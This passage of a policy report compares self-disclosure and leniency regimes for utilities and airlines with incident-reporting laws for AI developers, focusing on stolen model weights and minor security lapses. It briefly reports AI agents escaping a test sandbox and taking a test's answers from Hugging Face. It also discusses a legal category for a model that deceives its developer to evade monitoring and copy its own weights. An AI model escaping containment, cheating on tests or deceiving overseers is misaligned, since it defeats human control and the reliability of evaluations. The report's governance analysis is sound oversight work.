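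Southwest kept flying the planes, which made another 1,451 flights over the next nine days. When mechanics inspected them, they found cracks in several. The Transportation Department's inspector general found in *Review of FAA's Safety Oversight of Airlines and Use of Regulatory Partnership Programs* (2008) that the FAA's supervisory maintenance inspector for Southwest knew the planes were still in service. The supervisor had encouraged the airline to make a formal disclosure, which would have let it avoid a penalty, but did not tell it to ground the planes.

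The inspector general blamed an overly collaborative relationship between the FAA and Southwest. Southwest's manager for regulatory compliance was a former FAA inspector who had worked under the same supervisor. The FAA had also accepted repeated disclosures about missed safety orders without making sure the airline had fixed the underlying problem. Its office had let some required inspections of Southwest lapse for years.

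Outsiders could not have seen this from the disclosure. It became known because two other FAA inspectors complained and a congressional committee held a hearing in April 2008. The FAA had proposed a $10.2 million penalty that March, almost a year after the disclosure. Southwest settled for $7.5 million in 2009.

The inspector general recommended that the FAA check that an airline has a full solution before accepting a disclosure, and later confirm that the airline has carried it out. The report also proposed that a second, more senior official review each disclosure, and that inspectors who leave for an airline wait two years before dealing with their old office on the airline's behalf. These changes would tighten the FAA's oversight rather than make airlines more honest. Southwest had told the FAA about the missed inspections, but the danger continued because the official who received the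 information didn't act on it.

The program may still have been useful. In *Secondary Learning and the Unintended Benefits of Collaborative Mechanisms*, Mills and Reiss (2014) studied the FAA's voluntary programs and credited them with benefits beyond the correction of individual violations. In their account, regulators and airlines learned from the disclosures and from working on them together, and could use that knowledge elsewhere. This is plausible, and NERC hopes for something similar from its cause codes. But a case study of a program's participants can show that they learned something without showing that this reduced accidents.

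### What carries over to utilities

The warning about paperwork also applies to the CIP rules, but one of the explanations for it doesn't. The EPA's formula discourages companies from reporting violations that saved them a lot of money, because they must pay the savings back. The CIP enforcers charge nothing for a compliance exception, however much the utility saved. But a utility that put off an expensive repair must pay for it once it reports the problem, so utilities still have less incentive to disclose expensive problems than cheap ones.

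Fear of lawsuits is probably weaker as well. When a company admits polluting a river, its neighbors learn whom to sue. Utilities' reports under the CIP standards are confidential, and a late patch evaluation rarely injures anyone. Confidentiality should make utilities more candid than polluters, especially about serious weaknesses. But it also keeps outsiders from noticing when a Regional Entity has become too friendly with a utility. The Southwest case suggests that enforcement staff need a protected way to report this about their colleagues.

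Toffel and Short's result gives some support to narrowing audits for utilities that report their own violations and have a good record. But how much a record reveals depends on the inspections behind it. The Clean Air Act facilities in their sample had inspection histories that the researchers could match year by year. A utility that nobody has audited for six years may have a clean record because it is careful or because nobody has looked, and the study doesn't cover the second case.

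Researchers also couldn't repeat the study for the grid by counting disasters. Factories had enough accidental releases for a 20 percent drop to show up in a few years of data, and a ruptured tank is hard to miss. Successful attacks on grid control systems are far too rare to show such a drop, and an intruder may leave no sign. Researchers would have to measure something more common, such as the number of overdue patches on randomly chosen computers, and compare utilities that had disclosed violations with similar ones that hadn't.

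The Danish experiment suggests how enforcers could get more honest reports without raising penalties. People reported honestly when they knew the authority already had the figure from someone else. Outside companies hold similar records about utilities. A contractor knows when it dismissed a technician, and a software vendor knows when it released a patch and sometimes when a customer downloaded it. If auditors routinely asked for a sample of these records, a utility would have much less to gain from staying silent about its own delays. The method wouldn't help with problems that leave no outside record, such as an employee briefly opening a network port.

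Random selection would also be easy to copy. A Regional Entity could pick some utilities by lottery for an extra check of their patch records, tell a random half of the others that they might be next, and compare the number of self-reports from each group over the following year. This would avoid having every region change its policy at once, which spoiled the first year of FFT as a test.

The most direct lesson from Southwest is about how long a violation can continue after it is reported. The FAA's program required an airline to stop a violation immediately and allowed more time only for preventing another. NERC's rules treat both steps as mitigation, and a utility may have a year or more to finish. It may have to wait for a planned outage to patch a server, and an intruder can exploit the flaw in the meantime.

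NERC and FERC staff can't catch this through the annual sample of closed cases, because by the time they read a file, the server has been patched or the damage is done. The Regional Entity would have to ask, on the day the report arrives, whether the weakness is still open and what is protecting the equipment in the meantime. That question is more useful than most of those that utilities now spend months answering.

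## What must AI developers report about security lapses?

Whether a weakness is still open matters even more at an AI developer than at a utility, because a thief could copy a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. The developer can't cancel a stolen copy the way it can cancel a stolen password. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on other computers, remove its safeguards and pass it on.

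The laws written for AI developers mostly require them to report incidents, such as a theft. The grid's enforcers mostly handle lapses in which a protection failed but no known harm followed. Suppose a contractor dismisses an engineer whose login reaches the server holding a developer's newest weights. Nobody disables the login for six weeks, and the logs show that nobody used it. A similar lapse at a utility would violate the CIP standards, and the utility would be expected to report it. The AI developer would usually not have to report its lapse to anyone.

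### The rules in Europe, California and New York

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The European Commission (2025) published the details in the Safety and Security chapter of a voluntary Code of Practice. Most of the relevant developers have signed the Code, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Developers that have not signed must still obey the Act but can show compliance in another way.

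The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) took effect in January 2026. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies many of its definitions. New York's governor signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's summary, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

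| | European Union | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in the state |
| Deadline | 2 to 15 days, depending on the incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe an incident occurred |
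| Recipient | The EU's AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Confidentiality | The Act's confidentiality rules apply | Exempt from public records requests | Exempt from public records requests |
| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
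| Stated credit for reporting early | None in the Code | None | None |

Both states also require developers to alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Companies of any size that train frontier models must report incidents, but both laws penalize only "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

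The European rules have applied to new models since August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. For models already on the market when the rules began, developers generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026), another law firm. The EU has since postponed its main rules for high-risk AI systems, but not these.

### When is a theft reportable?

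In California and New York, stealing, tampering with, or gaining unauthorized access to a model's weights is a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury. Developers therefore don't have to report a theft under this category if the thief copies a model and does nothing visible with it. Even if someone later uses the copy to hurt people, the developer may never learn where the attacker got the model.

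The 24-hour rule doesn't close this gap. It applies when a critical safety incident poses an imminent danger, and a theft that hasn't yet hurt anyone doesn't count as a critical safety incident, even if the thief is dangerous.

Two other categories also require actual harm. One covers death or injury from a developer losing control of a model. The other covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the laws define by outcomes such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth category doesn't require any injury. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A developer would probably have to report a model that deceived it to get around monitoring and copy its own weights, but wouldn't have to report a foreign spy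 stealing the same weights.

The European Code is much stricter about theft. Signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved. The Code's examples include the "exfiltration" of weights, which it defines as "access or transfer" from secure storage by an unauthorized person or by the model itself. The duty to report applies even if nobody is hurt, and a reasonably likely suspicion is enough to start the process.

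A signatory could still argue that the duty doesn't cover a theft without known consequences. The AI Act defines a serious incident by its consequences, such as harm to health, property or critical infrastructure, and the Code gives the Act's definitions priority over its own. But the signatory would have trouble explaining why it had signed a code with a five-day deadline for reporting stolen weights.

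The first European report covers the basic facts: the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model and its role, and what the developer has done and recommends. The developer can report the root cause later. Developers must update the AI Office at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The final report must include any patterns connected to the incident, such as data on near misses.

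### Lapses without an incident

The Code defines a near miss as a situation where a serious incident could have happened but didn't. The engineer's forgotten login fits that definition, but the Code sets no deadline for reporting a near miss by itself.

The AI Office could instead learn of such a lapse through the Model Report, the document in which a developer explains why a model's risks are acceptable. The developer must update the report when there are reasonable grounds to believe that this explanation has been "materially undermined", and the Code lists near misses among the possible grounds. A cautious developer would report the login, but another might decide that disabling it had restored the protection and that the explanation still held.

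Even a cautious developer could take months to finish an update, because the Code allows a "reasonable amount of time" for it. The AI Office gets access within five business days after the company approves the update internally. Developers must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. These reports describe the security measures in place, so a report written after the repair could be accurate without mentioning that one of the measures had failed for six weeks.

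Under the Code, each developer sets a "Security Goal" naming the attackers it intends to withstand. These must include insiders and outside groups roughly equal to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. A developer that deliberately replaces one of the Code's listed security measures must explain to the AI Office why its alternative works as well. This resembles the exception requests that utilities used to file. The explanation shows the AI Office what protections the developer intends, but not how often they fail.

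| What the developer discovers | EU Code | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| A dismissed engineer's login could reach the weights, but nobody used it | No incident report, but possibly an updated Model Report | No incident report |
| Someone copied the weights, with no known injury | Report within five days | No incident report, unless the model deceived its developer |
| Someone copied the weights, and this led to an injury | Report the theft within five days | Report within 15 days in California or 72 hours in New York |
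| Staff skipped a security check that the company had publicly promised | No incident report, but possibly an updated Model Report | A violation if the company is large, but no express duty to report it |

The last row comes closest to a CIP violation. Both states require large developers to publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights. Breaking it carries the same maximum penalty as hiding an incident. If the framework promises to remove access within a day of a dismissal, the engineer's login is itself a violation, but neither law expressly requires the company to tell anyone about the violation.

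Enforcing these promises gives companies a reason to keep them vague, as with utilities' own policies. An AI developer can promise "timely" removal of access instead of removal within 24 hours. It can also change a promise it finds hard to keep, though it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days if the change is material.

Large developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about their compliance. This discourages a company that knows about a lapse from claiming a perfect record, though it can still say nothing. The rule exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A company that never checked its access lists could claim good faith more easily than one that checked and found the login, though a court might ask whether it was reasonable not to look. Companies therefore have a weak incentive to search for lapses, the same problem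 that Pfaff and Sanchirico found in environmental law.

California can also learn about lapses from employees. SB 53 protects employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they reasonably believe their company has violated the law and tell the state attorney general or a federal authority. A violation of the framework counts, even if nobody was hurt. Large developers must also let these employees raise concerns anonymously inside the company and give them monthly updates on the investigation. The CIP enforcers have nothing quite like this, but it relies on employees being willing to report their employer.

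New York could require more reporting without a new law. Its office may write rules that add reporting requirements "to facilitate safety and transparency", and these might cover security lapses.

### Penalties and the incentive to report

California's maximum penalty under SB 53 is less than 0.2 percent of a large developer's annual revenue. In theory, a utility that evaluates a patch two days late faces a higher maximum penalty than a developer that fails once to report a theft that results in death. In Europe, a company with worldwide turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

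The model used earlier for utilities shows how much the size of the penalty could matter. Suppose a theft becomes reportable, and the investigation and lost customer trust would cost the developer $10 million once the authorities know about it. If the penalty is $1 million for concealment and nothing for reporting, the developer saves money by reporting only if the chance of detection is above about 91 percent. With a $600 million penalty for concealment, the threshold falls below 2 percent. Actual fines would probably be well under the maximum, and many companies obey reporting laws without doing this calculation. Still, California's fine alone gives a company little reason to report.

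None of the three regimes promises a smaller fine to a developer that reports early. The Commission states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to the law firm act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, but the Commission can still investigate the underlying failure. The firm compares this to European data-protection law, under which reporting a breach doesn't automatically lead to a sanction.

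The AI Office may still be lenient in practice. It calls "technical compliance dialogues" its first tool and plans to use its formal powers when these are not enough. This helps companies that cooperate after the AI Office raises a concern, but it gives no particular advantage to those that report problems themselves. The AI Office may also struggle to find problems that companies don't disclose. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a Pour Demain report that found the office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

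### Has federal law replaced the state rules?

Congress has considered overriding the state laws but has not done so. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June House proposal by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) describes a draft that senators were negotiating in September. The draft would override state AI laws, give AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, written after the November elections, Smith (2026) expected the patchwork of state laws to continue, although a federal standard remained possible.

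SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. California and New York can also accept compliance with a federal reporting rule in place of their own if the federal rule is at least substantially equivalent. New York would still require a copy of each report.

Another federal law could cover some thefts that the state laws leave out. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 will require covered companies to report substantial cyber incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours, once CISA's implementing rule is in force. The rule CISA proposed in 2024 has no category for AI developers, but it would cover most large companies in critical sectors, including information technology. A developer in that group would probably have to report stolen weights even if nobody was hurt. The act also bars regulators from basing enforcement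 on information obtained solely through these reports, which is a stronger protection than the AI laws offer. The act would not apply to the unused login, because no cyber incident took place.

### What developers promise and what outsiders have found

Some developers have made their own promises about lapses. In the 2025 versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to investigate possible breaches of the policy, let staff report them anonymously, and inform its board of the substantial ones. It also promised to publish information about them "periodically", but set no deadline and did not specify how much detail it would give. In its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI promised to investigate reported breaches and correct those it confirmed, but did not commit to telling a regulator or the public about each one.

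Anthropic had already published one such account in October 2024, when it disclosed that it had finished a set of model evaluations three days late and had departed from its policy in other ways. It judged that all of these departures posed minimal risk. The disclosure closely resembles a utility's self-report of a late patch evaluation, except that a Regional Entity would have checked the utility's risk rating, and nobody had the authority to check Anthropic's.

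Outsiders have revealed other lapses. In May 2025, the journalist Brian Krebs reported that an employee of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had left a private access key in a public code repository. Anyone who found it could have queried unreleased models, including some that appeared to be customized for Musk's other companies. The security firm GitGuardian had warned the employee on March 2, but the key still worked on April 30, when the firm contacted xAI's security team. The key gave access to the models' answers but not their weights, so even the European code's rule on stolen weights would not have applied.

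In March 2026, *Fortune* reported that Anthropic had left unpublished documents in a publicly searchable data store, including a draft announcement of its Claude Mythos model. Anthropic blamed a human error in configuring its publishing software. Outsiders could find both lapses because the key and the documents were on the open internet. They could not have found a forgotten login on an internal server, so the known cases are a poor guide to how well developers protect their weights.

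## How could leniency for AI developers' security lapses be designed?

In July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that agents built on two of its models, one of them unreleased, had carried out the attack. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills in a sandbox, a computing environment cut off from the internet. They escaped through a previously unknown software flaw and took the answers to the test from Hugging Face.

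OpenAI described the episode voluntarily. Arnold and Llerena (2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*) doubt that the laws of California, New York or Illinois required it to, because the incident injured nobody and may not have met the laws' test for deception. They also point out that companies attract more scrutiny when they volunteer information than when they don't. A developer that admitted to a forgotten login would face the same added scrutiny, even if no attack had occurred.

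### What others have proposed

Arnold and Llerena would require developers to report model theft and evidence of security failures before anyone is hurt. For less urgent matters, they favor periodic reports, which companies could combine and anonymize so that nobody is punished for looking for problems.

Work on AI audits has drawn on environmental law since at least 2022, when *Outsider Oversight*, an early paper on the subject, included the EPA's Audit Policy in its survey of existing audit programs. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines a "safe harbor" much as that policy does, as reduced penalties or immunity for organizations that find violations through systematic audits, disclose them promptly and correct them, with exceptions for some serious or bad-faith cases. But it calls for this protection mainly for auditors and researchers, and warns that a broad liability shield for developers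 in return for shallow audits would give them "something for nothing".

Other proposals would reward the developers themselves. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests liability protection or "good faith" credits from regulators for companies that disclose near misses. *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (2025) recommends liability protection for good-faith reports in India's telecom industry, alongside mandatory reports of high-risk incidents. Few details have been worked out, and *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) finds little work on how to support voluntary reporting.

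Two bills in the U.S. House of Representatives are more specific. The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), which Representative Moran introduced in June, would give developers seven days to report stolen weights, credible attempts at theft, and some near misses. The government could not use a report to punish the developer for what it disclosed. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Obernolte introduced in July, would count any unauthorized access to weights as a critical incident, even if nobody is hurt. It would also require annual independent audits.

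These proposals mostly concern incidents, but the grid's enforcers have far more experience with minor lapses. The design choices below are inferred from that experience unless a proposal is named.

### Which lapses should qualify?

A developer can report a lapse only if it can tell that it has broken a rule, which is hard when the rule is a vague commitment it wrote for itself. The FRONTIER Act would have the Commerce Department set minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks, which must cover the protection of unreleased model weights. A few of these requirements could be precise duties, such as disabling a departing worker's login within 24 hours, reviewing the access list every 90 days, and recording every connection to the servers that store weights.

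The main objection to precise rules is that they go out of date and companies learn to satisfy them on paper. *Frontier AI Auditing* recognizes this danger but also warns that flexible standards invite companies to shop for a friendly auditor. These problems with precise rules would be smaller if the list of rules were short and the regulator revised it every year.

The next choice is whether to rate a lapse by the harm it caused or the harm it could have caused. FERC rejected "no harm, no foul" in 2012, and some AI proposals also cover potential harm. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would have developers set out a "national security case" for each model before deployment and report any event that weakens one of its claims. Moran's bill covers near misses in which only luck or some outside circumstance, not the developer's safeguards, prevented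 harm.

But the potential harm from stolen weights is nearly always severe, so every lapse could count as serious under this test. Estimating the probability of theft would not help much, since nobody has good data on it. A regulator could instead count the barriers that still stood between an unauthorized person and the weights.

| Barriers left during the lapse | Rating | Treatment if the developer reports it |
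|---|---|---|
| Two or more | Minimal | Log entry, no penalty |
| One | Moderate | Separate report, most of the penalty waived |
| None | Serious | Separate report, a smaller discount that the regulator has published in advance |

Counting barriers is crude because two may fail together if the same administrator controls both, and a developer will be tempted to count protections that don't work. The regulator should therefore count only barriers that outsiders have tested in the past year, and treat those that depend on the same account as one.

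### The penalty gap and the audit rate

Unlike the grid's rules for minor violations, the scheme would need to be clearly harsher on lapses that auditors find than on lapses that developers report. How much harsher depends on how often auditors would find an unreported lapse.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calculates how likely data-protection audits are to catch a fault. If an auditor checks 8 of a company's 20 controls and notices 80 percent of the faults in those it checks, the chance of catching a given fault is 32 percent in one audit and about 69 percent over three annual audits.

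Suppose an AI developer spends $200,000 handling a report, mostly on engineers' and lawyers' time, and pays no penalty for a lapse it reports. The formula used earlier for utilities then gives the penalty needed for a lapse that auditors find. All the dollar amounts are invented.

| Controls checked, of 20 | Chance that the audit finds the lapse | Reporting pays if the penalty is above |
|---|---|---|
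| 4 | 16% | $1,050,000 |
| 8 | 32% | $425,000 |
| 16 | 64% | $112,500 |

If a regulator rewards openness by cutting the audit from eight controls to four, it has to more than double the penalty at the same time. Otherwise, the developers it rewarded will have a reason to stop reporting.

If the developer must also pay $100,000 for a reported lapse, the penalty in the middle row has to rise to $737,500. The figure is the same if the developer instead spends $100,000 on searching per lapse found, assuming the search doesn't make auditors more likely to find the lapse.

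Some of these penalties would fall on developers that didn't know about their lapses, which may seem unfair. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) observes that regulators find it difficult to justify stringent penalties for isolated failures, since no system of governance can prevent every risk. A developer that knew about a lapse and hid it should pay several times more than one that didn't know, but if only those that knew had to pay, developers would be safer not looking for lapses. Better detection eases the problem by lowering the penalty needed, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* argues that automated checks can improve detection at almost no extra cost.

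### Who would find unreported lapses?

The FRONTIER Act's audits would cover developers that, over three years, took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI. Neither the developer nor the auditor could have a financial interest in the other. The depth of the audit matters as much as the auditor's independence. *Frontier AI Auditing* roughly estimates that a limited audit lasting weeks or a few months would cost $300,000 to $600,000. In such an audit, the auditor would rely heavily on the company's statements. An audit that gathers direct evidence over several months might cost $1 million or more. It could detect basic failures of security controls, but not a long-running effort to conceal them.

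The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that the government could assess developers itself. It argues that, with roughly five frontier developers, official assessments could be faster and more independent than those from a new industry of private assessors.

Either kind of auditor puts more outsiders near the weights. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) lists insiders among the most significant risks for weight theft and cites advice from the research organization RAND to reduce the number of people with access. For minor lapses, an auditor can usually check just the access lists and logs, which doesn't require access to the weights themselves.

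Penetration testers, whom a company hires to break in, can find weaknesses that no list of controls covers. If they fail to break in, a foreign intelligence service might still succeed.

Employees may know about lapses that neither auditors nor testers would find. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes an AI lab where staff can report noncompliance anonymously inside the company. Internal reports help managers who want to know about lapses, but staff need to be able to reach the regulator if managers are hiding something. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) favors rewards for whistleblowers and a ban on retaliation, but cautions that companies might use a very generous program as an argument against audits.

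Contractors should have the same protection, because they are often the first to know that someone has left or that a job was never done. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) says that broader coverage may strengthen accountability but might require developers to set up additional reporting channels.

### Repairs, signatures and logs

The scheme needs two repair deadlines. The developer should close the exposure within a day, by disabling the login or disconnecting the server, and could then have 60 days to correct the cause. The Southwest case shows why the first step is urgent. Reporting forms can blur the two steps. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* notes that an incident's "end date" might mean the day someone fixed the system or the day the harm stopped.

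If an intruder may already be inside, cutting off access to meet a one-day deadline can alert them and destroy evidence. The developer should be able to ask the regulator for a short delay, as long as someone is watching the route continuously.

Every quarter, the executive responsible for security would sign the log of minor lapses and state that it includes every lapse the company knows about. Signing once for the whole log would take less time than the affidavits FERC required for individual repairs. Anyone who hid a lapse from the log would also cause a senior colleague to make a false statement. British financial rules go further, since breaches of the conduct rules for senior managers must be reported to the regulator and can bring penalties.

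The evidence that signatures work is limited. *Frontier AI Auditing* cites research in which financial audits improved when the lead auditor had to sign the findings, but an auditor's job is to look for problems, while an executive might prefer not to hear about them. The signed statement should therefore also list the checks the company ran that quarter, so that a short log looks suspicious if it ran none.

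Developers would have to earn the privilege of logging lapses, as utilities do. A developer would lose that privilege if it left out a known lapse or repeatedly rated lapses as less serious than they were. A quarterly log is too slow for weaknesses that are still open, so developers would have to report those separately.

Repeat lapses should be judged by whether they share a cause, not by how many there are, or the developers that search hardest will have the worst records. Each log entry would give the system, the barrier that failed, and the dates when the failure began and ended, so that software could flag lapses that overlapped. But a thorough log will reveal more overlaps than a careless one, so a developer that notices an overlap and corrects its own rating should keep the discount for reporting.

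### Who would see the details?

The regulator needs each developer's name and the full facts, but publishing them would help attackers. Removing the names wouldn't resolve this conflict. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) describes anonymized reports as more suitable for sharing with other developers and outside experts than for the government. But with about five companies in the field, those developers could often guess the source from a description of the hardware.

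Other developers mainly need the lesson from a lapse, for example that access reviews tend to miss temporary servers. An industry exchange could pass it on, such as the Shared AI Findings Exchange, a draft plan for which Cybersecurity Dive describes. Members would report an AI security incident within four business days and publish a preliminary account within 30 days. A regulator would have to remove more detail from a report of a lapse than from a report of an incident, because other companies may have the same weakness and not yet know it.

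The public would get annual industry-wide totals, including how many checks companies performed and how many of the lapses auditors found had already been self-reported. The last figure would give some idea of how many lapses go unreported. Totals would not show which developer is careless, but publishing a count for each company would punish the one that reports most.

### Three hypothetical lapses

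A developer might protect its newest model's weights with three barriers, all tested by outsiders. Only people on an access list can log in to the storage servers, a second employee must approve any transfer, and a separately run network monitor blocks large transfers out of the data center.

**An overdue access review.** Suppose the 90-day review of the access list is due on March 31, but the security team completes it on April 20. It finds a researcher who moved to another team on February 10 and no longer needs access. The team removes the researcher's name that day and sets future access to expire automatically when someone changes teams. The approval rule and the monitor worked throughout, so two barriers remained. The developer rates the lapse as minimal and logs it without paying a penalty.

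If an auditor had found the late review first, the developer would have paid a penalty, even though the lapse was small. If the review were late again in the summer because the same manager was on leave, the earlier fix would have failed, and the developer would have to report the new lapse separately.

**An unlogged route to the weights.** On May 12, a penetration tester hired by the developer finds a temporary server that engineers set up on January 15 to move files between data centers. Anyone on the access list could use it to copy weights without a second person's approval and without going through the monitor. The server kept no record of connections. The developer disconnects it that day and reports it on May 14.

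The developer has no logs to check for misuse, so it has to look for indirect evidence, such as the storage servers' own records of which files were read. Only the access list still protected the weights, so the lapse is moderate. Suppose the penalty is $100,000 if the developer reports the lapse and $750,000 if auditors find it. Including handling, reporting costs $300,000, while staying silent costs $304,000 on average at a 32 percent chance of detection. The difference between the penalties is barely enough to make reporting cheaper.

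The dates then show that from February 10 to April 20, the researcher who should have lost access could have copied the weights through the unlogged server, with no barrier left. The log's "minimal" rating for the first lapse was therefore wrong, though the team could not have known this in April. The developer must now rate the combination as serious and interview the researcher. It loses the full waiver, but it keeps the published discount because it reported both lapses and corrected the rating itself.

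On the night of June 3, the monitor records an unusually large encrypted transfer from the storage servers to an unfamiliar address. The monitor should have blocked it but didn't. The cause could be a thief copying the model weights or a badly configured backup, and finding out may take a week.

The developer should notify the regulator within 24 hours, while it is still unsure whether the transfer was a theft. Moran's bill would allow seven days after a developer reasonably believes a theft has occurred, and require faster reports of continuing dangers. The FRONTIER Act would allow 72 hours, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill. If the transfer turns out to be a backup, the developer closes the case without a penalty for the false alarm and reports the monitor's failure as a lapse.

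Leniency for minor lapses no longer applies if the incident was a theft. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body, warns against confusing incident reporting with incident response. In a theft, the response comes first, because the authorities may need to trace the stolen copy and warn possible targets before anyone decides who was at fault.

Penalties alone may not be enough to make a developer report a theft. Suppose disclosure would cost it $10 million and the chance of discovery is 10 percent. The penalty for concealment would then have to exceed $90 million. Moran's bill allows up to $2 million a day, so the maximum penalty would reach $90 million after 45 days of silence if each day counts as a separate offense. If disclosure would cost $100 million, reaching the necessary penalty would take 450 days. Making it safe for employees to report the theft may deter concealment more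 than penalties do, because it raises the chance of discovery.

### Where the grid is a poor guide

NERC and FERC can learn something from a sample of 30 cases because there are hundreds to choose from. Five AI developers might log 200 lapses a year between them. A regulator could read every entry but could not learn much from the statistics. One badly run company could double the total, and a lottery for extra audits would have too few participants to show whether audits encourage reporting. The regulator's staff would also constantly deal with the same few companies, and might become as close to them as the FAA's inspectors were to Southwest.

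AI security standards are also less settled than the CIP standards, which needed years of correction. *Frontier AI Auditing* finds no generally accepted criteria detailed enough for auditing frontier developers. For a new duty, a regulator could borrow NERC's abeyance period and collect reports of honest mistakes without opening cases. The rapid improvement of attackers' tools is a harder problem. A sandbox that contained one model in January may not contain its successor in June, so a test from the past year can already be out of date.

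A theft of model weights can't be undone, unlike a power outage. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that aviation accepts that some failures will happen and invests heavily in learning from each one. AI developers shouldn't rely mainly on thefts to learn about weight security, so reports of minor lapses are more valuable for them than they are on the grid. A quick repair deserves less credit, however, because it does nothing about a copy that has already been stolen.

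State attackers have good reason to keep a theft secret. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but it cites research suggesting that AI data centers may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers. The lack of known thefts is therefore weak evidence that developers' defenses work. For the same reason, a developer should get little credit for finding no sign that anyone exploited a lapse.

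### No leniency, or protection for every report?

These differences support a case against any leniency. The developers are rich, and a single lapse could do irreversible damage. They are also few enough that a regulator could station inspectors permanently at each one, as US regulators do at nuclear plants and the largest banks. On this view, the regulator should find the lapses itself and penalize them all. The Institute for Security and Technology similarly wants developers to face liability for severe harms, with "no blanket safe harbor".

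Resident inspectors would be valuable, but they can't watch every login. They would depend on the developer's staff to tell them what had gone wrong, and staff would say less if every answer led to a fine. Penalizing every reported lapse would also make it more expensive for developers to look for lapses, as the Coors brewery discovered. The objection to leniency is much stronger for serious lapses, where the developer should have known that nothing was protecting the weights, so the discount in the table shrinks as the danger grows.

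Others would protect every report. *Beyond Training* summarizes an argument by Chatzipanagiotis that the EU should separate AI incident reporting from liability and create independent investigators, as aviation has done. Moran's bill adopts the first part, the separation of reporting from liability. Courts and agencies could not use a report, or material created solely to prepare it, against the developer that submitted it, except to enforce the reporting duty. The developer would still be liable for the underlying failure if someone could prove it with independently obtained evidence.

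This protection makes sense for a suspected theft, because a day's warning could be worth more to the government than any fine, and the developer's lawyers would have less reason to delay the report. But if it covered every lapse, a developer could neglect its access reviews for years and face little penalty for the failures it reported. The bill also bars governments from using the reports to regulate the developer. An official who learned from a report that a company never checks its access lists might have to show a risk to national security or public safety before acting on it.

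The rule on independent evidence would also cause disputes. If a report mentions an unlogged server and an auditor examines that server the next week, the developer will argue that the auditor's evidence came from the report. The law could prevent some of these disputes by stating that logs and emails created in the ordinary course of business are never protected, even if a report led investigators to them. An independent investigator could then receive the protected report and act on the danger immediately, while enforcement staff built any case from the company's existing records.
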